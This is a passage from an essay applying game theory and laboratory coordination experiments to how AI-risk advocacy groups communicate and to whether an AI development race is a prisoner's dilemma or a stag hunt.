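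Olson's theory may not fit advocacy groups well. He considered it of little use for charities and committed ideological groups. He could extend it to charities by counting a donor's sense of moral worth as a private reward, but then no evidence could refute it. In a footnote he allowed that people who expect a utopia might rationally work for it even in a large group, because a tiny share of an enormous benefit can outweigh what they give up. The same reasoning applies to people who think advanced AI could kill everyone, for whom even a very small reduction in that chance could outweigh a lost invitation.

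Olson's argument also depends on how contributions add up. He allowed that the first unit of a public good is often the most expensive, since a group may have to set up an organisation before it can get anything. But he treated contributions as substitutes, so whatever one member provides leaves less for others to do. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* described his logic as a many-player prisoner's dilemma. The newer edition points out that free riding can occur in other games too. Someone may want to avoid paying for a police force that millions of others support, yet be willing to join a local vigilante group if there were no police. That person gains by holding back when everyone else contributes, but not when nobody does.

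### How contributions combine

Jack Hirshleifer, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983, corrected in 1985), dropped the assumption that contributions add up. Suppose three groups score 8, 5 and 2 out of 10 for how plainly they speak about AI risk.

- If contributions add up, the public gets 15, and an extra point from any group is as good as one from any other.
- If the weakest link decides, the public gets 2. Hirshleifer's example was a dike around a circular island, where the sea comes in at the lowest point. Only the vaguest group can improve matters.
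- If the best shot decides, the public gets 8. In a search for a cure, for instance, everyone may benefit from the best result and have no use for the rest. Only the plainest group can improve matters, unless another overtakes it.

Hirshleifer expected free riding to be mildest in a weakest-link game, where anyone who holds back also reduces their own benefit, and worst in a best-shot game, where all efforts but one are redundant. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and their results strongly confirmed it. Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link model to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

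The two groups visiting an official fit this scheme. When their voices added up, the groups were in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a harmony game if speaking demanded little of them. When the official ignored a lone alarmist, both groups had to speak to have any effect, so they were in a stag hunt. When one voice achieved nearly as much as two, they were in a snowdrift game.

Many real cases fall in between. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, studied a softer kind of weakest link, where an extra unit does the most good if it comes from whoever has given less. In their examples, each of two countries can give up to two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If a lone unit is worth 2 to each country and a matching unit adds another 2, matching covers its cost, and both countries giving the maximum is an equilibrium. If a lone unit is worth 3 and a matching unit adds only 1, neither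 country wants to match the other's first unit. Both would get 4 if each gave two units, but either could then cut back to one and get 4.5. Advocacy groups could have the same problem. If one blunt group gets most of the message across, the others may prefer to stay mild, even though it would work much better if they all spoke bluntly.

A public good may also need a minimum number of contributors. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, by Palfrey and Rosenthal, analysed games in which the good appears only if enough people make a fixed contribution. With this kind of threshold, the two questions can be misleading. Suppose officials still listen only if at least eight of the ten groups from before speak plainly, but all ten groups now benefit if officials listen. If the other nine speak plainly, the tenth gains by softening, because officials listen anyway and it keeps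 its invitations. If none of the others do, it also gains by softening. Two yeses point to a prisoner's dilemma, but if exactly seven others speak plainly, the group's choice decides whether officials listen, and it may well gain by joining in.

With more than two groups, a third question is whether there is some number of other speakers at which this group would want to join them. If so, the groups may have a good equilibrium to aim for. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that the efficient number of contributors, here eight, is an equilibrium. Reaching it takes trust, as in a stag hunt. But two of the ten groups can stay out and still benefit, and all ten would like to be one of those two, as in a snowdrift game. The groups stop competing to stay out only if officials insist on hearing from all ten, which makes trust much harder.

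### Four guesses about risk clarity

Any of these patterns could describe how the public and officials come to understand AI risk, and each predicts something researchers could look for.

If plain messages add up, understanding should rise gradually with the amount of plain speech, and it shouldn't matter much who it comes from. One group's silence would have little effect. This case is closest to Olson's, in which groups may need funding or some other separate reward to speak plainly.

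Perhaps one famous book would be enough. If so, surveys would show understanding jump after it came out and change little after a second book of the same quality. The other groups would do little harm by being mild, and could help most by promoting the best communicator they can find. The danger is that everyone waits for somebody else to write the book.

On the weakest-link view, one respected body's vagueness might cancel the effect of what all the others say, because an official who would rather wait can always cite it. More plain statements from other groups would then change nothing until that body made one too. The view is hard to believe if it applies to every group, because some group will always be vague and nobody would ever learn anything. It is more plausible for the few bodies that an official treats as authorities, and for joint letters. If every signatory can veto a sentence,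 the text will be about as plain as the most cautious signatory allows.

Or officials might believe the warning only when enough credible bodies agree on it, however good any single source is. The first few plain statements would achieve almost nothing, the next one or two would change a great deal, and later ones would add little. This seems the most likely of the four for officials, because a minister who acts on one group's word takes a personal risk, which agreement among several respected bodies reduces.

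These patterns would be hard to tell apart. A serious AI accident could change many minds at once, and anyone reading a survey taken afterwards might credit whichever book or statement had just come out. The number of voices needed to persuade may also depend on the audience. If one book can persuade the public but officials respond to how many credible bodies speak, the same group faces something like a snowdrift game when it writes for the public and a stag hunt when it addresses officials. It could sensibly leave the book to someone else and still need to speak plainly to officials.

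### When groups want different stags

So far every group has wanted the same thing from working together. Suppose instead that two groups both want a joint campaign, but one wants it to demand an international treaty and the other mandatory safety tests. In the table, the treaty group's payoff comes first.

| | Tests group backs the treaty | Tests group backs tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty group backs the treaty** | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
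| **Treaty group backs tests** | 3, 3 | 4, 5 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told in 1957. A man and a woman want to spend the evening together, but he would prefer a prize fight and she would prefer the ballet. As in a stag hunt, the game has two equilibria. Both are better for everyone than going separate ways, but unlike in a stag hunt, the players disagree about which is better.

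Trust doesn't settle that disagreement, because each group can be certain that the other wants a joint campaign and still not know which demand to back. If both hold out for their favourite, they get 3 each. There is also an equilibrium in which each group chooses at random, backing its own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then back the same demand in only four cases out of nine and average about 3.67 each, which is less than the 4 either would get if they agreed on the other's favourite.

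The two groups need to bargain. They could toss a coin, or campaign for the treaty this year and for tests the next, and either would give each group an average payoff of 4.5. One group could also choose the demand while the other chooses who speaks for the campaign. A group that mistakes this game for a stag hunt will keep assuring its partners that it is committed, when they want a say in what the campaign is for.

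Bargaining can also fail badly. Thomas Hobbes's account of the state has the same structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hobbes thought people would be better off under any sovereign than under none, but some sovereigns suit some citizens better than others, and a war over the choice can leave them without a state.

A bargain is possible only if each group would rather join the other's campaign than work alone. CeSIA's refusal to sign the joint letter suggests that it valued the vague text less than a separate, plainer one. In the table, that would mean replacing a 4 with a number below 3, such as 2. If both groups feel that way about the other's demand, the only equilibrium is for each to campaign for its own. Neither joint campaign would then make both groups better off, so working separately would not be a coordination failure.

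## Laboratory evidence on how cooperation collapses and recovers

In a laboratory stag hunt, experimenters set the payoffs and explain them, so every player knows that full cooperation would be best for all. If cooperation fails, the likely reason is that the players doubt one another. These experiments show how little doubt it takes to ruin a joint effort, and what can sometimes revive one. Because they give the players a shared goal, they can't show whether advocacy groups agree on what to ask for.

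### When the lowest effort sets everyone's pay

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played several rounds without being able to talk. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times their own. The experimenters then announced the lowest effort. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link game with seven levels of effort.

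| | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You choose 7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **You choose 4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **You choose 1** | – | – | $0.70 |

The game has seven equilibria, one for each effort level, because nobody gains by changing alone when everyone chooses the same effort. Everyone does best when all choose 7. A player who chooses 7 earns 60 cents more than by choosing 1 if everyone else also chooses 7, but 60 cents less if even one person chooses 1. With a single partner, choosing 7 is worth the risk if the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to choose 7. With 15 others deciding independently, each has to be more than 95 per cent likely to do so.

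In the large groups, choices were widely scattered at first and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the players were choosing an effort of 1. In all seven sessions, the lowest effort was 1 in every round after the third.

The players understood the game well enough. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 per cent chose 7 immediately, and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round. But those rounds of almost perfect cooperation did not give the players enough confidence in one another to continue when effort cost 10 cents a step again, and within five rounds 84 per cent were choosing 1.

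Pairs playing for the same payoffs did much better, as long as the partners stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90 per cent of players reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters formed new pairs every round, effort showed no clear trend. Someone with a permanent partner can choose 7 at a loss for a round or two in the hope that the partner will follow, but there is little point in doing that when the partner will change the next round.

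Later researchers tested intermediate group sizes. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several of these experiments, all with seven levels of effort.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round five | Lowest effort was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
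| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the decline in cooperation happens by the time a group has six members. A joint letter with ten signatories, any of whom can veto a sentence, is therefore well inside the range where cooperation collapses in these games. In other games, ten people may be too few to show how larger groups would behave. *Ten Isn't Large!* describes a bank-run experiment in which the behaviour of groups of ten did not predict that of larger groups when the better equilibrium was risky enough.

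### The cost of being let down and the reward for joining

A stag hunter has to weigh how much he loses if his partner hunts hare against how much he gains if his partner also hunts stag. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, varied this loss and gain separately. They had 70 students at Brown University play sixteen two-person stag hunts at once, for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, two stag hunters got 90 points each and two hare hunters got 60 each. The games differed in what the two players got when one hunted stag and the other hare. One randomly chosen game from one round counted for money, at $35 per 100 points.

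By the last round, these percentages of players were choosing stag:

| Payoff for hunting hare while the other hunts stag | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | Gets 30 | Gets 20 | Gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **85** | 50% | 21% | 11% | 9% |
| **65** | 84% | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| **45** | 96% | 80% | 40% | 19% |
| **25** | 97% | 96% | 91% | 57% |

Each row shows the effect of changing what a stag hunter earns when their partner hunts hare. When hunting hare beside a stag hunter paid 45, the share of players choosing stag fell from 96 to 19 per cent as the lone stag hunter's payoff fell from 40 to 10. In the first round, the share in the same four games had ranged only from 84 to 43 per cent, so experience made the players more sensitive to the payoffs. Each column shows the effect of changing the reward for joining a stag hunter instead of hunting hare. When a lone stag hunter earned 20, the share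 choosing stag rose from 11 to 91 per cent as the payoff for hunting hare beside a stag hunter fell.

The payoff for hunting stag alone works like insurance. It affects whether players hunt stag, even though neither collects it when both do. If advocacy groups respond the same way, a funder could promise to cover the losses of any group that spoke plainly when others didn't, and might rarely have to pay.

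Risk dominance predicted these choices only roughly. In the game with payoffs of 45 and 20, a player should hunt stag if the partner is more than 47 per cent likely to do so, yet only 40 per cent of players chose stag in the last round. In the game with payoffs of 85 and 40, a player needs to be 80 per cent sure that the partner will hunt stag, and half chose it. Sessions of the same game also sometimes diverged. With payoffs of 25 and 10, one session rose above 90 per cent stag, while another fell below 20.

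Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 players. Where hare was risk-dominant, the share hunting stag in the eighth round ranged from none to all, depending on the session. Some of this variation seemed to come from how often the same two people met. Stag was also much more common when new participants played just one of the sixteen games than when people played all of them at once, and it rose to high levels even in the game with payoffs of 65 and 20, where hare is risk-dominant. So the payoffs indicate which changes should help, but they don't reliably predict the point at which a group will start to cooperate.

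How much a player gains from choosing correctly may also matter. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games that differed in this gain. In all three, a player had to be 80 per cent sure that a partner would choose stag before stag was worth choosing. The 192 subjects played for 75 rounds. When they had more to gain, they chose their best option more consistently, responded more to earlier rounds, and ended up at hare more often. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* challenges the last result. When its experiments held constant the spread of stag's possible payoffs relative to hare's, a larger gain made no difference to how often people chose stag. Changing that relative spread had a sharp effect. Players in the 2001 study may have avoided stag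 mainly because its possible payoffs were so far apart.

### How the first round can settle the rest

Crawford also describes a second game run by Van Huyck and his colleagues. Nine people again chose efforts from 1 to 7, but their pay depended on the group's median effort, meaning the fifth-highest of the nine. Players earned more when the median was higher and less the further their own effort was from it. One player choosing 1 can't pull the median down to 1, and the groups didn't collapse. With a few small exceptions, each group settled within five or ten rounds on its first-round median. Some groups therefore stayed at a middling effort even though everyone would have earned more if they had all gone higher, because anyone who went higher alone earned less.

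If officials listen once enough credible bodies agree, advocacy groups' situation is closer to this game than to the one where the lowest effort determines the outcome. One cautious group would do limited harm, but early choices could last, so a field that started out vague might stay vague for years even if no one still preferred it.

Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that a group may keep failing because its members are cautious, rather than because it failed before. A coalition's long record of mild statements fits either explanation. If its members are stuck because of past failures, a single coordinated push might move them for good, but if they are cautious by temperament or because of their funding, they will drift back.

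These results also explain why economists disagree about how common coordination failure is. Failure is close to certain in large groups whose pay depends on the lowest effort any member makes. Most people cooperate in pairs that stay together, or when they lose little if others let them down, and some economists think failure is the exception both in the laboratory and outside it.

### Growing a group from two

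Weber was puzzled that many large organisations coordinate well, since large groups in the laboratory almost never did. But few organisations start out large. Two founders can learn to trust each other and then take on newcomers who already know how things are done.

To test this, Weber used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower. In five sessions, twelve students played together from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 in all five. In nine other sessions, two students played for five or six rounds while the other ten watched. The spectators then joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone had seen in advance. In three more sessions, the newcomers waited in a different room and didn't know what had happened before they joined.

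All but one of the pairs settled on an effort of 7 before they grew, and the other settled on 6. Among the nine groups whose newcomers had watched before joining, the lowest effort at twelve members was still 7 in three groups. It was 3, 4 and 5 in three others, and had fallen to 1 in the remaining three. In all three groups whose newcomers had seen nothing, the lowest effort had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each of these groups chose an effort below 7 on their first turn.

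The full groups of twelve played only four or five rounds, which is little time to show whether the gains would last. Three groups were at 7 when they reached full size. One stayed there to the end, and the other two dropped in the last two rounds, as often happens when players know a game is about to finish. By the fourth round at full size, four of the nine groups with informed newcomers were at 1, compared with four of the five that had started large. If each session counts as one observation, that is fairly weak statistical evidence. The successes are still striking, because no group that started with twelve ever reached 7.

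Of the 34 falls in the lowest effort across these sessions, 24 happened when someone joined. One group came to expect the lowest effort to fall by one with each newcomer, and several members lowered their own effort in advance. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let four participants act as managers and decide how quickly to add people. All four added people too quickly at first. Two started again and added people more slowly, and their groups reached twelve members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

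Large cooperative groups can grow without an experimenter planning their growth. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let people leave and merge groups in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Efficient large groups formed in most of the communities they studied. These groups grew around small seed groups whose members worked at full effort and didn't overreact when someone's effort slipped. Most of the players who were doubtful early on eventually cooperated.

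This suggests starting a coalition with two or three advocacy groups that already trust each other, and letting others see what happens when those groups speak plainly. A newcomer that hears only about the coalition's good intentions is more like the students who waited in the other room. The coalition would also have to add members slowly, which is difficult for people who think they have only a few years to act.

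### A bonus that ends

Weber's method does not help a group that is already large and stuck. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether changing the payoffs would. They put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into 58 "firms" of four, which stayed together for thirty rounds. In each round, every player had 40 working hours and chose to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 of them on a task that helped the firm. Each player earned 200 points, minus 5 for each hour they spent on the task, plus a bonus for each hour spent by the firm member who spent the fewest.

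The bonus was 6 for the first ten rounds. If all four members of a firm put in an extra hour, each gained 1 point, but anyone who did it alone lost 5. For a player starting from zero hours, adding one was worthwhile only if they thought each of the other three was at least 94 per cent likely to do the same. After ten rounds, at least one member was putting in no hours in 45 of the 58 firms.

The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms. Ten rounds later, the lowest effort had risen in 33 of them. Of the 38 that had been at zero, 15 now had all four members at 40 hours, and 11 were still at zero. In the ten firms where the bonus stayed at 6, the experimenters also stopped the game and announced the bonus again, but the lowest effort didn't rise.

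A large bonus worked no better than a small one. Of the firms that had been at zero effort, 7 out of 24 reached full effort with a bonus of 14, compared with 8 out of 14 with the smaller bonuses. Yet a bonus of 14 lowers the confidence a player needs in each colleague from 94 to about 71 per cent, while a bonus of 8 lowers it only to about 85. Brandts and Cooper concluded that raising the bonus worked mainly as a signal. All four players saw the increase at the same time, and each knew that the others had a reason to try again.

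Someone still had to raise their effort first. In all 38 firms, at least one member raised theirs by 20 hours or more as soon as the bonus went up, and the firms where several members did so tended to do better later. After each round, players could see all four efforts, without names. In a related experiment where players saw only the lowest effort, far fewer firms recovered, presumably because nobody could tell that a colleague was trying. Advocacy groups can read one another's public statements, but they can't as easily see what other groups tell officials in private. If one group is blunt in a closed meeting, others may not follow because they don't know about it.

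After ten rounds at a bonus of 14, the experimenters cut the bonus in 19 firms for the last ten rounds. The average lowest effort rose in the nine firms where the bonus fell to 10. It dropped sharply in the ten firms where the bonus returned to 6, but stayed above its starting level. Eight of those ten firms had raised their lowest effort above zero before the cut. Near the end, lowest effort was as high as before the cut in four of the eight and had fallen back in the other four.

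These firms differed in how members reacted when a colleague reduced their effort. In two of the four firms that kept their gains, nobody reduced their effort after the cut. In the other two, someone did, but the rest held steady and the firm recovered. In the four that lost their gains, other members responded to the first reduction by lowering their own effort in the next round.

Half of the firms that had improved kept their gains for about ten rounds after losing the whole bonus. In Van Huyck's large groups, coordination had collapsed within five rounds once effort stopped being free. The firms had only four members, which probably helped, and the players could see who was still trying. This gives some support to the simulations by Kitts and colleagues, in which a temporary change in payoffs could have lasting effects. A funder who wanted to try this with advocacy groups would do better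 to announce modest support for all of them at once than to quietly give one a large grant.

Delaying the bonus increase made recovery a little harder. When the bonus rose only after twenty rounds, players responded just as strongly at first, but those who had raised their effort gave up sooner if others didn't follow.

### What the players knew and the groups don't

Most of these players were students who earned around $20 to $40 for an hour or two. A player who chose 7 and was let down lost 60 cents and could try again straight away. An advocacy group that loses a funder or its access to a ministry may wait years for another chance, or close. Such groups have more reason to be cautious and fewer chances to learn from failure, so recovery is likely to be slower outside the laboratory than it was in Barcelona and Cleveland.

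Many staff at the advocacy groups know one another, an advantage that most of the players lacked. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, measured how close the members of a group felt and then had them play a weakest-link game. Closer groups did much better, and the result held up in a preregistered replication. This was mainly because members of close groups expected more of one another, rather than because they cared more about one another's pay. Advocacy groups can also talk, which most of these players couldn't. Avoyan and Ramos, in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, found that talk helped most when players gradually bound themselves to what they said.

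The players also knew exactly what success was worth, because a printed table showed that they would each get $1.30 if everyone chose 7. Advocacy groups have no such information about what would happen if all 45 organisations spoke plainly about AI risk. Officials might act, or they might stop listening to all of them. A group that stays mild because it expects the second outcome doubts that speaking plainly would work even if everyone did it, so seeing its partners' good record wouldn't change its mind.

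None of the Texas subjects thought that an effort of 4 was better than an effort of 7, but the organisations that wrote the joint letter without naming any risks may have thought their vague version was better than a specific one. If so, a bonus for signing could have produced more signatures on the vague version.

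## How knowledge of a danger changes the incentive to cooperate

Developers and governments, like advocacy groups, can be the hunters in a stag hunt. They have to decide whether to hold back or press on, and their beliefs about the danger affect which game they are in. Rivals who think the danger is slight may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but the same rivals may be in a stag hunt if they think it is serious. Clearer knowledge of the risk could therefore make it easier for them to cooperate, even if the groups that produced it never asked for cooperation.

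Many people assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) looked extremely unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out and fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash wrote on social media in 2026 that stopping made sense only for someone who put the chance of doom well above 50 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, answers both with a short model.

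### When a race becomes a stag hunt

Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds it, nothing changes and each gets 0. If either does, there is a chance *q* that the builder loses control of it, and then both sides get *D*, for doom. Otherwise the builder gets *W* and the other side gets −*W*. If both try to build it, each is equally likely to finish first.

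- A side that races alone gets (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* on average.
- A side that pauses alone gets −(1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*.
- If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each gets *qD*.

Suppose racing alone leads to doom with probability *q* and to winning otherwise, where winning is worth *W* and doom is worth *D*, a negative number. Racing alone then beats a joint pause only if (1 − *q*)*W* is larger than *q*|*D*|, which is true when *q* is below *W*/(*W* + |*D*|). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, *q* must be below 1/10.

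With a 5 per cent chance of doom, a side's payoffs are:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −1.40 |
| **Race** | 0.50 | −0.45 |

Racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 per cent chance of doom, they are:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −2.60 |
| **Race** | −1.00 | −1.80 |

Now each side does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do, so this is a stag hunt. Only the sides' estimate of the danger has changed, not the prize or the rivalry.

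*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that help developers cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little exposure if others don't cooperate, little advantage from not cooperating when others do, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. In the two tables, a higher chance of doom encourages cooperation mostly by reducing the advantage of not cooperating when the other side does. The gain from racing while the other side pauses falls from 0.50 to −1.00. Exposure, the loss from pausing while the other side races, falls only from 0.95 to 0.80.

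Ash's figure of 50 per cent would be right if winning were as good as doom is bad. The post's author thinks the people in charge see doom as much worse than winning is good, and notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the chance "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind "probably non-negligible". The author concludes that, given these leaders' own views, a deal with China should be possible, at least in terms of game theory.

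### Stable but hard to reach

The post works out only when a joint pause becomes stable, but its payoffs also determine how much trust a side needs before it should pause. At a 20 per cent chance of doom, a side does 1.00 worse by racing than by pausing if the other pauses, and 0.80 worse by pausing than by racing if the other races. It should therefore pause if it thinks the other is more than 0.80/1.80, or 44 per cent, likely to pause. In general, the confidence it needs is (1 − *q*)*W* divided by *q*|*D*|.

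| Chance of doom | Confidence needed that the other side will pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

When *q* is above 2*W*/(2*W* + |*D*|), or about 18 per cent, the figure drops below one half and pausing becomes risk-dominant. Between 10 and 18 per cent, two sides that were already pausing would have no reason to stop, but two sides that were racing and knew little about each other would probably keep racing. A chief executive who puts the chance of doom at 12 per cent might sincerely want a pause and still be right to race, unless they were at least 81 per cent sure that their rivals would pause. The post is therefore more convincing about whether a pause would last than about how the two sides would reach one.

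If these numbers are roughly right, greater clarity about the risk would have very uneven effects. Raising an official's estimate from 2 to 8 per cent would leave the game unchanged, but raising it from 12 to 20 per cent would almost halve the trust that a pause requires.

Both sides also have to change their minds about the danger. If one side puts the chance of doom at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the first will race whatever the other does. The second can predict this, so it races too, because its expected loss is 1.80 from racing and 2.60 from pausing alone. Campaigners who convinced only Washington, or only the most worried developer, would therefore not have changed either side's best choice.

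*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar band in a model where a disaster wipes out only the gains of those who skipped safety precautions. If skipping them makes development 1.5 times as fast, and the prize for finishing first is large, everyone does better if all take precautions once the risk is above about 33 per cent. But careless development keeps spreading until the risk reaches about 78 per cent. Under these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for most of that band and becomes a stag hunt at about 67 per cent. Cimpeanu and colleagues also found that careless development was much rarer when a few participants had far more connections than the rest, which suggests that regulators might influence a whole industry through a handful of firms.

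People may not respond to risk as smoothly as these formulas imply. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in which pairs of people ran a race of this kind. A winner who had skipped every precaution had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the treatment. The theory predicted more restraint at 90 per cent than at 60, but the planned comparison found no clear difference. Later careless choices were associated with what the opponent had just done, who was ahead, and how the player had begun. Once people think a danger is serious, what they see their rivals doing may matter more than a further increase in the estimated risk.

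### How large the prize looks

The 10 per cent threshold assumes that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and readers of the post questioned that ratio. One suggested that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner could use all the resources within humanity's reach for its own ends. If the two are equal, a pause becomes stable at 50 per cent and risk-dominant only at 67 per cent.

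The same reader raised a more personal incentive for individual leaders, which is that building superintelligence quickly might let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that government officials mostly don't think about this, though the heads of AI companies might. Someone predicted in another comment that officials would start to think about it at about the same time as extinction, because both follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

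Explaining how powerful AI could become may raise an official's estimate of the prize as well as the danger, which would be a serious problem for risk clarity. Suppose an official who accepts the whole argument moves from a 5 to a 20 per cent chance of doom, but also comes to think that winning is worth 3 instead of 1. The chance of doom needed to leave the prisoner's dilemma then rises to 25 per cent, so the official is still in one.

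Winning could also be worth less than it seems. Askell and colleagues note that companies often do better by entering a market late, when they can learn from whoever went first, and that the idea of a race with a definite finish line is speculative. If developers are only competing to stay a few months ahead, the gains from winning may be modest.

Fear of losing to a rival affects how much trust a side needs before it will pause, but according to the post it has no effect on the 10 per cent line. That line comes from comparing a joint pause with racing alone, and nobody loses to a rival in either case. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a side that puts the chance of doom at 20 per cent needs to be 62 per cent sure the other will pause, up from 44. If losing does the loser no harm, because the winner shares most of its values, 29 per cent is enough. But in that case, two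 sides who put the chance of doom below about 5 per cent would both rather race than pause together, so they have no cooperation problem to solve.

In a stag hunt, a treaty needs no penalties, but each side has to be able to tell that the other is keeping to it. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they could, since nuclear tests leave seismic and atmospheric traces, whereas AI development takes place inside data centres and produces a file. The essay treats the race as a lasting prisoner's dilemma, partly because a lead in AI may keep growing, whereas overfishing eventually empties the sea and so shrinks the reward for cheating. But it accepts that the game would start to look like a stag hunt if the racers came to share the knowledge that racing makes them likely to lose control. The two posts therefore disagree mainly about what the racers believe, and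 less about the theory.

Inspection and fear of the danger can partly replace each other. With the original payoffs, if inspectors could make each side 70 per cent sure that the other would pause, pausing would make sense for anyone who put the chance of doom above 14 per cent. Better monitoring of the computing power used for training, which the essay recommends, would therefore help even if nobody became more worried.

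### How likely, how bad and how close

Several experiments have tested how a known danger affects cooperation, mostly with climate change in mind. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If the fund fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start. When that probability was 90 per cent, five groups out of ten reached the target. At 50 per cent, one did, and at 10 per cent, none did.

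A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each player would keep an average of €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. The low-risk groups were therefore right not to pay. But half of the high-risk groups also failed, although success would have left their players with five times as much as paying nothing.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) applies a similar game to AI researchers who choose whether to follow an ethical norm. Each researcher who follows it gives up a fraction *c* of what they have. If too few follow it, everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* with probability *r*. Both *m* and *r* are values as researchers perceive them, and only their product affects the incentive. A researcher whose choice decides the outcome gains by following the norm only if *rm* is greater than *c*.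 If *c* is 0.1, a 20 per cent chance of losing nine-tenths is reason enough to follow it, and so is a 90 per cent chance of losing two-tenths.

LaCroix and Mohseni simulated 100 researchers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Cooperation was most likely when groups were small, cooperating required little sacrifice, and the perceived risk was high. In a poster on the same work, they also advise getting both the probability and the consequences right, and warn that combining many proposals may make them less likely to succeed.

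Everyone in both of these games knows how much cooperation is enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) removed that knowledge. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed too few, each member lost a further sum. Before choosing, the players proposed a group target and pledged contributions, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

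| Chips needed | Loss if the group falls short | Groups that avoided the loss | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold at which the loss would begin. With a known threshold, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged, although they still talked as though they were cooperating and their average pledge was slightly higher.

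Uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma because it reduces what one more chip is worth to its buyer. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have contributed 149, buying one more saves the buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range makes the loss only one percentage point less likely. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, so nobody acting for their own benefit would spend €1 on it, even though it is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

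By this reasoning, cooperation should survive if the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough, which with these payoffs means less than 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with another 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss.

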